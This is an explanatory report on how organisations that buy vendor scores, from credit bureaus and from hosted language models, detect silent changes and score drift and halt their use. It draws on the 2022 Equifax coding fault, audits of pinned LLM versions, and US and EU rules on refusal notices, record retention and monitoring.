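# Vendor-Supplied AI Scores in Regulated Decisions: Monitoring for Drift and Halting When Scores Change

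## What a vendor-supplied score is and how it enters a decision

A vendor-supplied score is a number that an outside firm (the vendor) computes about a person and sells to an organisation (the buyer) that uses it to make a decision about that person. European Union law calls the buyer the deployer. Lenders buy credit scores to decide who gets a loan and at what price, and insurers, employers and hospitals also buy scores. Many scores come from conventional statistical models, which apply a fixed formula to a set list of facts. Others now come from large language models (the technology behind chatbots), which take in a whole document, such as a CV, and return a rating.

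### From the application to the notice

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a car loan. The bank sends identifying details, such as her name and address, to a credit bureau, a firm that keeps files on people's borrowing. The bureau finds her file, which holds raw records of accounts, balances and late payments. Its software turns those records into attributes, which are summary facts that a scoring model uses. One attribute is whether a person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. This example comes from a consent order against the bureau Equifax, in which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2025), describes how scoring models such as FICO's use attributes. Equifax also sold attributes by themselves, and other firms computed their own scores from them. If an attribute is wrong, a lender can therefore receive a wrong score even when the vendor's model works correctly.

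The model combines the attributes into one number, and the bank compares that number with its cut-off, the score at which the decision changes from approve to decline. The bank chooses its cut-off for a particular model, and the same score can mean something quite different on another. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four language models score CVs from 0 to 100, and the best-fitting cut-off ranged from 53 to 73 across the models. An employer that keeps its cut-off at 60 when the vendor swaps models unintentionally changes its hiring standard.

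Some lenders leave a gap between the scores they approve and the scores they refuse. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the US rule about credit decisions, describes a "gray band" of middling scores that go to a person for judgment. For these lenders, a shift in scores also changes which applications a person reviews.

If the bank declines the loan, CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires it to write to the applicant within 30 days of her completed application. The letter must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she missed the qualifying score is not enough, because the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored. One accepted way to pick them is to compare her result on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and to report the factors where she fell furthest behind.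 A false attribute that lowers her score may therefore also appear in the letter as a reason for the refusal. The letter is often the first chance for anyone who knows her real history to see that attribute.

### Data the buyer sends and data the vendor holds

Whether an organization has handled the data behind a score matters a good deal for testing. The bank in this story never saw the file behind the score, but an employer that uses a CV screener uploads the CV itself, so it has handled everything the vendor scores.

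A buyer that supplies the data can keep an exact copy and send it again next week. The set-up in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) makes the logic plain. Each CV gets its score alone, against a rubric for the occupation:

$$s = f(r, q)$$

Here *r* is the CV, *q* the rubric, *f* the scoring system and *s* the score. Any comparison between candidates happens after scoring. If *s* changes while the employer holds *r* and *q* fixed, either *f* has changed or *f* is partly random. A fixed test set is a collection of such unchanging cases, which the buyer submits for re-scoring on a schedule. This method works less well for a screener that compares candidates with each other, because the result also depends on who else is in the pool. When Roy and colleagues asked models to compare candidates, they found that the result could also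 depend on the order in which the candidates were presented.

A buyer sends a credit bureau little more than an identity, and the bureau applies its formula to a file that changes whenever another lender reports a payment. The same woman may correctly score 12 points higher next month because she has paid down a card. The bank cannot keep her file from changing, so without the bureau's help it cannot run the simple test available to the employer. It has to examine many applicants' scores together to work out whether something has changed.

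A buyer may not know which of these arrangements it has bought. In January 2026, two job applicants sued the hiring vendor Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that the company compiles data about candidates from social media and other online sources. The complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that the company then scores candidates from 0 to 5. If a vendor did work this way, an employer could send the same CV twice, get two different scores, and blame the model when the vendor's data about the candidate had changed.

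### Why a score changes

There are four possible causes, and they call for different responses.

The vendor may have retrained the model, introduced a bug into the software that computes attributes, or put a different model behind the same product name. With language models, much more can change, because a hosted model runs inside a stack of other software. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates changes to the model itself (further training, or compression to make it cheaper to run) from changes to the surrounding system, such as the standing instructions, the safety filters, or the routing that decides which model handles a request. Any of these could change a rating while the model's public name stays the same.

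The buyer may have changed its own data pipeline. For example, a new application form might record monthly income in a field that used to hold yearly income, or new software for extracting text from CVs might drop the headings. The vendor's system then receives different input, even though the system itself has not changed. Language models are exposed to this because they process a document's layout and wording along with its facts. In the CV experiments in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, scores moved when the presentation changed but the candidate's competence did not. A buyer who looks only at the scores could easily mistake its own fault for the vendor's.

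Scores may shift because the people being scored have changed. A lender will see lower scores if it starts advertising to students or if its customers have just been through a wave of layoffs. The scores may still be accurate. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists changes in clients and market conditions among the things a bank should consider when judging whether a model still performs as expected. The bank may need to respond, perhaps by revisiting its cut-off, but it has no fault to report to the vendor.

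The remaining cause is randomness in the model. A conventional scoring formula normally returns the same number for the same inputs. A language model builds its answer out of tokens (words or pieces of words) and draws each one according to a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Identical inputs often produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. This happens because computers round when they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order depends on which other requests the vendor's machine is processing in the same batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting difference in the last digit is enough to change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

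The effect can be large. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. When the company used software that prevented the batch from affecting the output, all 1,000 answers were the same. This software slows the service, and a buyer of a hosted model usually cannot switch it on. Tests of smaller models have found less variation. In *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of medical AI agents, disagreement between repeated runs at temperature zero fell to zero for three of four models that the auditors ran locally. For a model hosted by an outside company, it remained at 0.023, where zero means perfect repeatability.

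Randomness also affects some applicants more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical variations hardly matter when the model gives a token a probability close to 0 or 1, but matter a lot between 0.2 and 0.8. If two ratings are about equally probable for an applicant and the cut-off lies between them, chance may decide whether the applicant gets a loan. But randomness by itself scatters scores in both directions, so it is a poor explanation for thousands of scores that all drop and stay down.

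### Drift, versions and halts

*Score drift* is any change over time in the scores a buyer receives, whatever the cause. A *silent change* is a change in what the vendor's service returns that the vendor does not disclose with a version and a date. This definition follows that of a "silent update" in Abraham and Bucknall. A vendor that emails its customers that it has "improved the model this quarter" has still made a silent change, because no customer can match the email to a particular score. Drift and silent change can occur separately. A different mix of applicants can cause drift with no change at the vendor, and a vendor can replace a component without disclosing it and without noticeably moving a particular buyer's scores.

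A *version identifier* is the name or number a vendor uses for one particular model. An *alias* looks much the same in the buyer's software, but the vendor can redirect it to a newer model. For example, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, requests for gpt-5.6 go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, led to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. As *LLM Code Smells* (2026) points out, a program that calls an alias can start to behave differently even if nobody has edited its code.

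A *pinned version* is a version identifier that is meant always to return the same model. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the model behind an identifier will stay the same for as long as the identifier exists. This promise does not cover aliases. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, reviewed the documentation and contracts of six firms that serve language models and found that only Anthropic promised a fixed model without restrictions. Even that promise does not cover the infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Setting the temperature to zero does not pin the version either, because it reduces variation within one model but does not affect which model the vendor serves later.

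A *halt* stops a score from determining decisions, for all cases or for a defined group, such as applicants with very short credit histories. During a halt, the buyer decides those cases using a *fallback*, such as manual review or an earlier version of the score. The buyer can still receive and store the halted score but no longer uses it to approve or decline anyone.

### A running example

In this invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and declines everyone who scores below 660. On a normal day it approves 700 and declines 300. Then a fault at the vendor lowers the scores of 3% of applicants by at least 25 points. A coding fault at Equifax caused an error of this size in 2022.

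The fault affects 30 people a day. Ten of them should have passed but now fall below the cut-off. If everyone affected loses exactly 25 points, these ten have true scores between 660 and 684. For an applicant with a true score of 672, the lender receives 647. The other 20 get the same decision they would have got without the fault. Some of them still pass, though they may pay a higher interest rate if the lender prices by score, and the rest would have failed anyway.

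This hardly shows in the lender's totals. Approvals fall from 700 to 690, and the approval rate from 70% to 69%. Each affected score falls by exactly 25 points, which lowers the average across all applicants by three quarters of a point. The number of approvals also varies by chance from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 14 if applicants are independent ($\sqrt{1000 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 14.5$). The daily loss of 10 approvals is smaller than this ordinary variation, but after three weeks it has harmed 210 people.

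### Why the buyer is badly placed

The lender is responsible for those 210 refusals. Its name is on the letters, and where a credit report played a part, the notice whose contents the Federal Reserve sets out must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. Yet the lender did not cause the fault and could not see it directly. The vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, and the Federal Reserve guidance accepts this but holds that the principles of model risk management still apply to the bank. With language models, Facchini observes, monitoring falls to the party that "neither changes the model nor observes when it changes", since any change that vendors disclose appears on a website and not in the response that carries the score. Checking the vendor's claims is also hard, as Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine providers let an outsider confirm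 that the model it serves is the one its published evaluations describe. Nor can the lender find the error in its own loan records, because the people it wrongly declined never borrow and so have no repayments that would show the score was wrong.

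## How vendor scores have changed without the buyer being told

For about three weeks in the spring of 2022, the credit bureau Equifax sent wrong scores to American lenders and insurers. Regulators, a court and the mortgage trade press have since documented this unannounced change in unusual detail, including what went wrong, how many people it affected and when the buyers found out. The evidence on language models is newer and comes from experiments, chiefly Facchini's repeated audit of models from five providers between September 2025 and October 2026.

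### The fault at Equifax

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server, which computes credit scores. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), which Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the findings, the company had put "test code" into its live system. The new code used a fixed date to calculate attributes that depend on the current date. Programmers often fix the date in tests so that every run gives the same result, which may explain the error. Until 8 April, the server applied scoring models such as FICO's to these wrong attributes.

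National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) gives two examples of the attributes at risk, from information that Equifax had sent to resellers: the number of credit inquiries within one month and the age of the oldest account. In an invented example, the code's date is frozen at 1 January 2022, and a woman applies for a loan on 1 April. Her oldest account is exactly ten years old, but the code calculates its age as nine years and nine months. The code also counts two credit card inquiries from mid-December as falling within the past month, although they are more than three months old. Both errors lower her score. A man who applied for four cards in March might get too high a score, because all four inquiries fall after the frozen date and the code may miss them.

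The calculation has this form:

$$s = f(a(h, t))$$

Here *h* is the history in a person's file, *t* the date, *a* the code that turns *h* and *t* into attributes, *f* the scoring formula and *s* the score. The fault replaced *t* with a constant. It did not change the files, as Equifax has repeatedly stressed, so an applicant who checked her credit report would have found nothing to dispute. The formulas also stayed the same, so a lender that asked whether FICO's model had changed would have been correctly told that it had not, and the model's version identifier would have stayed the same throughout.

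Lenders that bought only the attributes were not protected either. SharperLending, a reseller, told its customers in *Equifax OMS Issue Remediated* (2022) that the fault affected requests in every format, including those sent through its connection to Equifax's newer cloud service. The wrong scores also led insurers to overprice some policies, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*.

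In the same month, a separate coding error at Equifax corrupted *h* itself. The CFPB found that it duplicated disputed collection accounts (debts that had gone to a debt collector) in 46,400 files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While removing them, it found 10,000 more that its systems had generated since January 2020. The CFPB did not estimate how this affected scores. Repairing the date calculation was enough to make the next score Equifax sold correct, but after Equifax repaired the duplication code, the bad records stayed in the files for months, and anyone who scored those files in the meantime was still using them.

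### How many scores moved, and how far

According to the CFPB's order, the date fault gave more than 600,000 people scores that were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. These numbers come from Equifax's own analysis.

On 2 August 2022, Equifax (2022) reported that just under 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more, roughly twice the CFPB's later figure of 139,000. The most likely explanation is that the CFPB counted only falls. Equifax did not say whether the scores rose or fell, but the Wall Street Journal, as summarised by PYMNTS, reported that some scores were 20 points too high and others 20 points too low. If Equifax's figure covers both directions, up to about 160,000 people may have had scores at least 25 points too high. Some of them could have received loans that the lender would otherwise have refused, leaving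 the lender with the risk.

The class action that followed covers many more people, about four million according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) includes anyone for whom Equifax reported a score or attribute that differed at all from what it would have been without the fault. The class therefore includes people whose scores rose, people whose scores moved by a point or two, and people with a wrong attribute but a correct score.

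The counts of lowered scores depend on whether they include "soft" inquiries, which do not appear on a person's credit report. Equifax estimated that about 51,000 people in Pennsylvania had lost points, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement the state filed in a Philadelphia court, notes that this estimate leaves out an unknown number of soft inquiries. The omission may be small, since including soft inquiries in New York raised the count from about 76,000 to just over 77,000, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

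Proportions are a better guide to what a single lender would have seen. National Mortgage Professional's source reported that about 88% of mortgage scores from the affected server did not change. Fewer than 9% moved by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. This fault is much milder than the one in the running example, which itself barely changes the lender's approval rate. Some of Equifax's errors also raised scores, which would have partly offset the falls in any average. A mortgage lender that watched only its average score and approval rate would have had very little chance of noticing the fault.

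### When the fault ended and when lenders heard

Equifax's 2022 statement said the fault ended on 6 April, while the CFPB gave 8 April. The Pennsylvania settlement resolves the discrepancy, stating that Equifax began investigating on 22 March, partly fixed the problem on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April. By August 2026 Equifax was also using 8 April, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) shows.

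SharperLending told its customers that the fault ended on 6 April, and Fannie Mae (2022), a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, gave the same date in its notice to lenders. A lender that relied on these notices and reviewed its decisions only up to 6 April would have missed any wrong scores it received on 7 and 8 April. In the running example, where the fault wrongly refuses ten people a day, the review would have missed up to 20 people.

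The first notices to lenders seem to have gone out in May. SharperLending's is dated 19 May. On 27 May, National Mortgage Professional reported that lenders had first heard about a week earlier, and Fortune (2022), citing the Wall Street Journal, also placed the first disclosures in May. Some customers may have known sooner. Equifax's chief executive, Mark Begor, told an investor conference in June that the company had been working with customers "over the past five or six weeks", which puts the start of that work between late April and late May, depending on the day he spoke. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, lenders and insurers with potentially harmed customers received notices in the summer, so the May notices were probably general warnings and the details came later.

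If 19 May is about right, lenders heard about the fault nine weeks after it began and almost six weeks after Equifax had fully fixed it. A lender that halted the score on receiving the notice would have halted one that was already correct. The letters had also gone out by then. The 30-day deadline for sending them had passed by 8 May for anyone who completed an application during the fault. Lenders could use the notice only to start finding and correcting past decisions.

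For that work the lenders again depended on Equifax, which looked for the affected scores by comparing those it had sold with simulated scores calculated without the fault. Lenders had neither the files nor the code to do this. SharperLending's customers had to wait for Equifax to send them details of the affected transactions, with the analysis due by the week of 23 May. Fannie Mae reminded lenders that they were obliged to correct wrong credit data. Freddie Mac told them to update and resubmit loan files still in process, as HousingWire's *Freddie Mac* reported, and warned that those mortgages might otherwise need manual underwriting.

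The CFPB imposed a penalty on Equifax and ordered it to review any system change that it could reasonably expect to materially affect people's files or reports, and to monitor the results of all changes. The monitoring is probably more valuable. Equifax presumably didn't expect test code released into its live system to alter millions of scores, so a review limited to changes with an expected effect could miss a similar fault.

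### A pinned language model after one year

Equifax eventually confirmed its fault and gave dates, but a buyer using a hosted language model may never get that information. As Facchini recounts, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions, although OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. Facchini examines what happens to a pinned version, which is supposed to prevent such changes.

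The task was to screen startups for investment. Each model received a pitch for an AI language-learning tool and a short founder profile, then replied whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 216 profiles combined 36 names, three for each gender in six origin groups, with six universities, one elite and one non-elite in each of three countries. Each model judged every profile 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run. The project took 248,400 calls, most of them for a third study that also varied the pitch.

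Study 1 tested gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a pinned version from OpenAI, on 14 September 2025 and again exactly one year later, using byte-identical prompts. Facchini measured each preference with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. Founders from elite universities received €16,950 more than others in 2025 (*d* = 0.47) and €12,966 more in 2026 (*d* = 0.37). Over the same year, the premium for founders with French names over those with White American names fell from *d* = 0.30 to zero, and the penalty for having attended a Chinese rather than an American university shrank from 0.24 to 0.10.

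A joint test of all nine such effects gave *p* = 0.005. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. Facchini also ran the model again five weeks after the second audit, to see how much it varies over a short time. The elite premium was 0.38, almost unchanged. It had changed about ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks, and the effect for French names had changed about four times as much. For three of the nine effects, including the one for female founders, the yearly change was no more than twice the five-week change and could be ordinary variation.

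gpt-4.1 chose to invest in every founder in both 2025 and 2026, but it divided the money differently in 2026. A fund that tracked the model's approval rate would have seen 100% in both years.

The evidence has weaknesses. Answers about the same founder name tend to resemble each other, so 5,400 calls carry much less information than 5,400 independent observations would. When Facchini treated the 36 names as the units of analysis and corrected for testing nine effects at once, no single change remained significant (the corrected *p* was 0.131 for French names and 0.585 for the elite premium). The results therefore support the conclusion that the overall pattern changed, but not that any one preference did. The 2025 run also did not record which model OpenAI reported having served, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only record of which model was requested is the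 code Facchini ran. Facchini formulated the current hypothesis after collecting both years' data. The outputs are also not enough to determine why the pattern changed. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or put a different model behind the same identifier.

A result from another vendor is stronger in that it survived correction at the level of names. Facchini tested Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 in September and October 2026 with the same identifier and settings, and its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88. The amounts the model gave to identical profiles also became much more scattered. Something about the service may have differed during the October run, since the first five of the 25 repetitions took 48 minutes and the other 20 took only 18. But one repeat is too few to tell how much this model normally varies. The premium for a third model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, rose from 0.27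 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, so anyone who had compared two short tests of it on different days could easily have mistaken its instability for an update.

### When the vendor replaces the model

Facchini audited four models in 2025 but could repeat the audit on only one a year later, because the other three were no longer available in the same way. In Study 2, Facchini compared each of the four with the successor its provider offered in September 2026. In the table, the premium is the extra money for founders from elite universities, and the older model's figure comes first.

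| Model from 2025 | What happened to it | Successor | Premium (*d*) | Premium (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Still available | gpt-5.6-sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | gemini-3.7-flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Left the hosting firm Together AI's serverless service on 14 May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
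| mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | mistral-large-2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

All the models favoured founders from elite universities, so an audit of the old model would have correctly predicted the direction of the new one's preference, but not its size. In a joint test, the successor's pattern of effects differed from the original's in all four pairs. The evidence that the elite premium itself changed is weaker, since only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. In three of the pairs, Facchini tested the old model in 2025 and the new one in 2026, so the differences could partly reflect when the models were tested. Only the OpenAI models were tested on the same day.

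The two measures in the table often diverge. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled in *d*, because the new model's amounts varied much less and *d* is the premium divided by the standard deviation. Between OpenAI's two models, the premium nearly doubled in euros but barely changed in *d*. A buyer comparing an old model with a new one should therefore measure the change in the units it uses to make decisions, whether those are euros, points or approvals.

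The change from DeepSeek to its successor is the clearest warning. The old model funded 59% of founders, and the share was 7 percentage points higher for those from elite universities. The new model funded 74%, and that gap grew to 33 points. Among funded founders, the elite advantage shrank from 30,435 euros to 9,403. An auditor who repeated last year's check of the amounts alone would have concluded that the preference had fallen by more than two thirds, and would have missed its growth in the decision about whom to fund.

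Facchini calls it version drift when a vendor changes how it delivers a model that is still in place, and product drift when the vendor removes or replaces the model. The Equifax fault resembles version drift, since the formula stayed the same and the code around it changed. Either kind of drift can happen while the model's name stays the same. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, and from 8 October it routed requests for that name to gemini-3.8-flash. Google documented the switch, but a buyer that did not read the documentation would have kept requesting the old model without knowing that the answers came from the new one. When Facchini tested gemini-3.8-flash directly in October, its elite premium was 0.61, compared with 0.41 for gemini-3.7-flash in September.

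Equifax could restore the correct calculation and work out what each affected score should have been, because it still had the files and the formulas. After a vendor retires a hosted model, however, a buyer can no longer run old cases through it or return to it if its successor performs badly. The buyer can compare the two models only by using tests it ran while the old one was still available.

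## What the law and supervisors expect of the buyer

Both American and EU law treat the decision as the buyer's own, even when the vendor's mistake caused it. Equifax paid a penalty for its coding fault, but lenders sent the letters refusing people credit. The buyer's duties regarding the vendor are less settled. A buyer needs to know whether it must monitor a bought score, keep records of it, stop using it when something looks wrong, and explain decisions based on it. As of December 2026, American lenders have firm duties to explain refusals and keep records, but banks have only guidance on monitoring. The clearest duty to stop using a suspect score is in the EU's AI Act, but it does not apply until December 2027.

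### Model risk guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance for banks on managing the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's version, a letter called SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how banks test their models since 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

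Regulators expect banks to validate vendor models, which means checking that they perform as expected, even when the vendor withholds its code and data. According to the Federal Reserve, sound practice is to learn how the vendor's model works, what data the vendor used to develop it and how well it performs. The bank should then keep monitoring the model and compare its output with actual outcomes. For a credit score, this comparison (outcomes analysis) means checking whether people with higher scores repay more often. It is slow because a lender has to wait months for borrowers to miss payments. A fault that lasts three weeks will end long before it shows up in repayment data, so a bank that wants to catch one has to monitor the scores themselves.

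The new guidance gives no metric or threshold for monitoring, and how often to monitor depends on the model and its importance. SR 11-7 was more specific. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists early-warning metrics and the verification of computer code among the topics that the new guidance no longer discusses in detail. Both are directly relevant to a fault like Equifax's, which was in the code.

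The guidance can apply to a lender that buys only attributes, because its section on vendor products covers data as well as complete models. The regulators' definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, though, and a program that calculates the age of an account may well fall outside that definition. The regulators also want banks to consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same data. A bank that fed Equifax's attributes into separate models for cards, cars and mortgages could have had three faulty models at once.

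The guidance describes a model inventory as common industry practice and encourages adequate documentation, but it sets no retention period and does not mention a log of individual scores. If a model no longer performs as expected, the bank may need to adjust its output, recalibrate it or redevelop it. A bank that buys its score can usually only adjust the output without the vendor's help. The regulators leave the bank to decide whether and when to stop using the score.

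None of this is enforceable, and the regulators state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. They can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of models. An examiner could not fault a bank simply for having no drift monitor, but could act if an unmonitored score led the bank to break consumer law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick notes that the equivalent figure in the old guidance was $1 billion. Smaller banks with unusual exposure to models may still find the guidance relevant. The higher figure probably leaves out many of the banks that depend most on vendors, since a small lender is less likely to have staff who could build or test a score.

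### When a language model scores the applicants

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) because the regulators consider these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a vendor's statistical score but not a rating the same vendor produces with a language model. Some products are hard to classify, such as one where a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and passes the figures to a conventional formula. For anything outside the guidance, the regulators refer banks to their own general risk management and governance.

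The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence". Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that this is now the federal government's term for AI under an executive order. The framework sorts uses into four illustrative risk tiers, with real-time credit decisions in the highest and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The tier depends partly on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal letter.

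Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, under the framework, a single validation may not be enough when outputs vary between runs or when a third party modifies the system. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* says banks should also consider whether their vendors have to give advance notice of material changes. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions procedures for suspending a system and records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. Legal 500 adds that, after an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that the correction is complete.

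The OCC's framework comes much closer to the buyer's problem than SR 26-2 does, but it is no more binding, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish such a framework, and that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Even so, a bank should expect examiners to ask about its use of AI. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks how they use AI in lending, how they oversee vendors and whether they have "kill switches".

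The regulators' guidance on third-party risk also applies, because it covers a bank's relationship with a vendor, whatever technology the vendor uses. The current version, issued in 2023, covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. In September 2026 the regulators proposed to replace it. The 2023 guidance remains in effect until they adopt a final version, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*. The regulators have extended the deadline for comments to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

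Under the proposal, a vendor would need heightened oversight only if a failure could cause serious harm, such as a non-trivial violation of law, and that harm were materially likely. A bought credit score easily meets the harm condition, since a fault can cause many applicants to be wrongly refused. The likelihood is much harder to judge, because vendors make changes without properly disclosing them. Examiners would defer to a bank's reasonable judgment, so a bank that had never noticed a problem might rate the likelihood as low and monitor the vendor lightly. But never having noticed a problem is weak evidence, because most lenders had little chance of noticing the Equifax fault.

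Under the proposal, a bank might not have to inspect a vendor's subcontractors, but it would still have to answer for their errors. For example, if a vendor builds its score on a language model that another company hosts, the bank would oversee that company only through the vendor. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes that a bank remains fully accountable when an AI tool inside a vendor's product malfunctions, even if the bank has no contract with the tool's supplier. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) likewise expects banks to stay liable under the proposal for what vendors do in regulated activities.

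### Reasons for refusal and retention of records

The rules on refusing credit bind all lenders, whatever kind of score they use. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets the 30-day deadline for notifying applicants and requires specific reasons. A lender that makes a counteroffer has 90 days to send a refusal notice if the applicant does not accept it. If a lender tells applicants only that they may ask for reasons, they have 60 days to ask, and the lender must supply the reasons within 30 days of the request. Lenders must meet these requirements even if they cannot see inside their vendor's model.

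When the lender used a credit score from a bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the letter to give the score, the date it was created and the main factors that lowered it. Lenders generally take these factors from codes that arrive with the score, so a vendor's error can go directly into the letter.

In a hypothetical case, a lender's cut-off is 660, and it picks its reasons for denying credit by comparing each applicant's points with the average for applicants who barely passed. A fault then makes one woman's oldest account look newer than it is and her old credit inquiries look recent.

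| Factor | Average of those who just passed | Her correct points | Her points under the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account | 60 | 62 | 55 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 50 | 52 | 34 |
| Balances relative to limits | 75 | 71 | 71 |
| Total, including 480 for everyone | 665 | 665 | 640 |

The applicant should have passed with a score of 665. The lender refuses her at 640 and gives recent inquiries (16 points behind) and the age of her oldest account (5 points behind) as its two main reasons. Both reasons are false, and the letter omits balances, the only factor on which she really is behind. If she responds to the letter by putting off other credit applications, she will be trying to fix something that was not a problem.

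People whom the lender would have refused anyway can also get false reasons. A man with the same points except for 50 on balances has a correct score of 644, so the lender is right to refuse him. Because of the fault, his letter still lists balances first but wrongly lists recent inquiries second. In the running example, the fault affects 3% of applicants. If those applicants are a random sample, they include about nine of the 300 people a day whom the lender rightly declines, in addition to the ten it wrongly declines. Over three weeks, up to 400 letters could contain a false reason, almost twice the number of wrong refusals.

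Even without a fault, a language model can write a plausible reason for any score, but the law requires the lender to state the factors it actually scored. If the model gives a different reason when it rates the same application again, the lender has little basis for choosing between the two reasons.

Regulation B gives lenders a good reason to monitor their scores, though it does not require them to. A wrong notice is not a violation if it results from an inadvertent error, such as a computer malfunction, and the lender corrects it as soon as possible after discovering it. To use this defence, the lender must show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. It is debatable whether a vendor's error qualifies, but a lender that never checked its scores would struggle to show that it had such procedures.

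Lenders must keep applications, the information they used to evaluate them and the notices they sent for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for most business credit. The period is longer if the lender knows it is under investigation. Twenty-five months can be too short for a bought score. The last refusal letters from the Equifax fault were due by 8 May 2022, so a lender could have discarded its final records in June 2024, before the CFPB published its findings in 2025. Applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The retention rule also does not explicitly require the lender to record which version of a model produced the score, so even a complete file may not show whether a fault affected the score.

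### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies many vendor-supplied scores as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and screening job applicants. Article 26 sets out the buyer's duties.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a buyer to monitor the system on the basis of the vendor's instructions for use. This gives the vendor considerable influence over the monitoring, since vague instructions leave the buyer little to check against. The buyer must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty covers the CVs an employer uploads, but not a credit bureau's files, which a bank doesn't control.

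The buyer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk. It must also inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, without undue delay. If the buyer identifies a serious incident, it must inform the vendor immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

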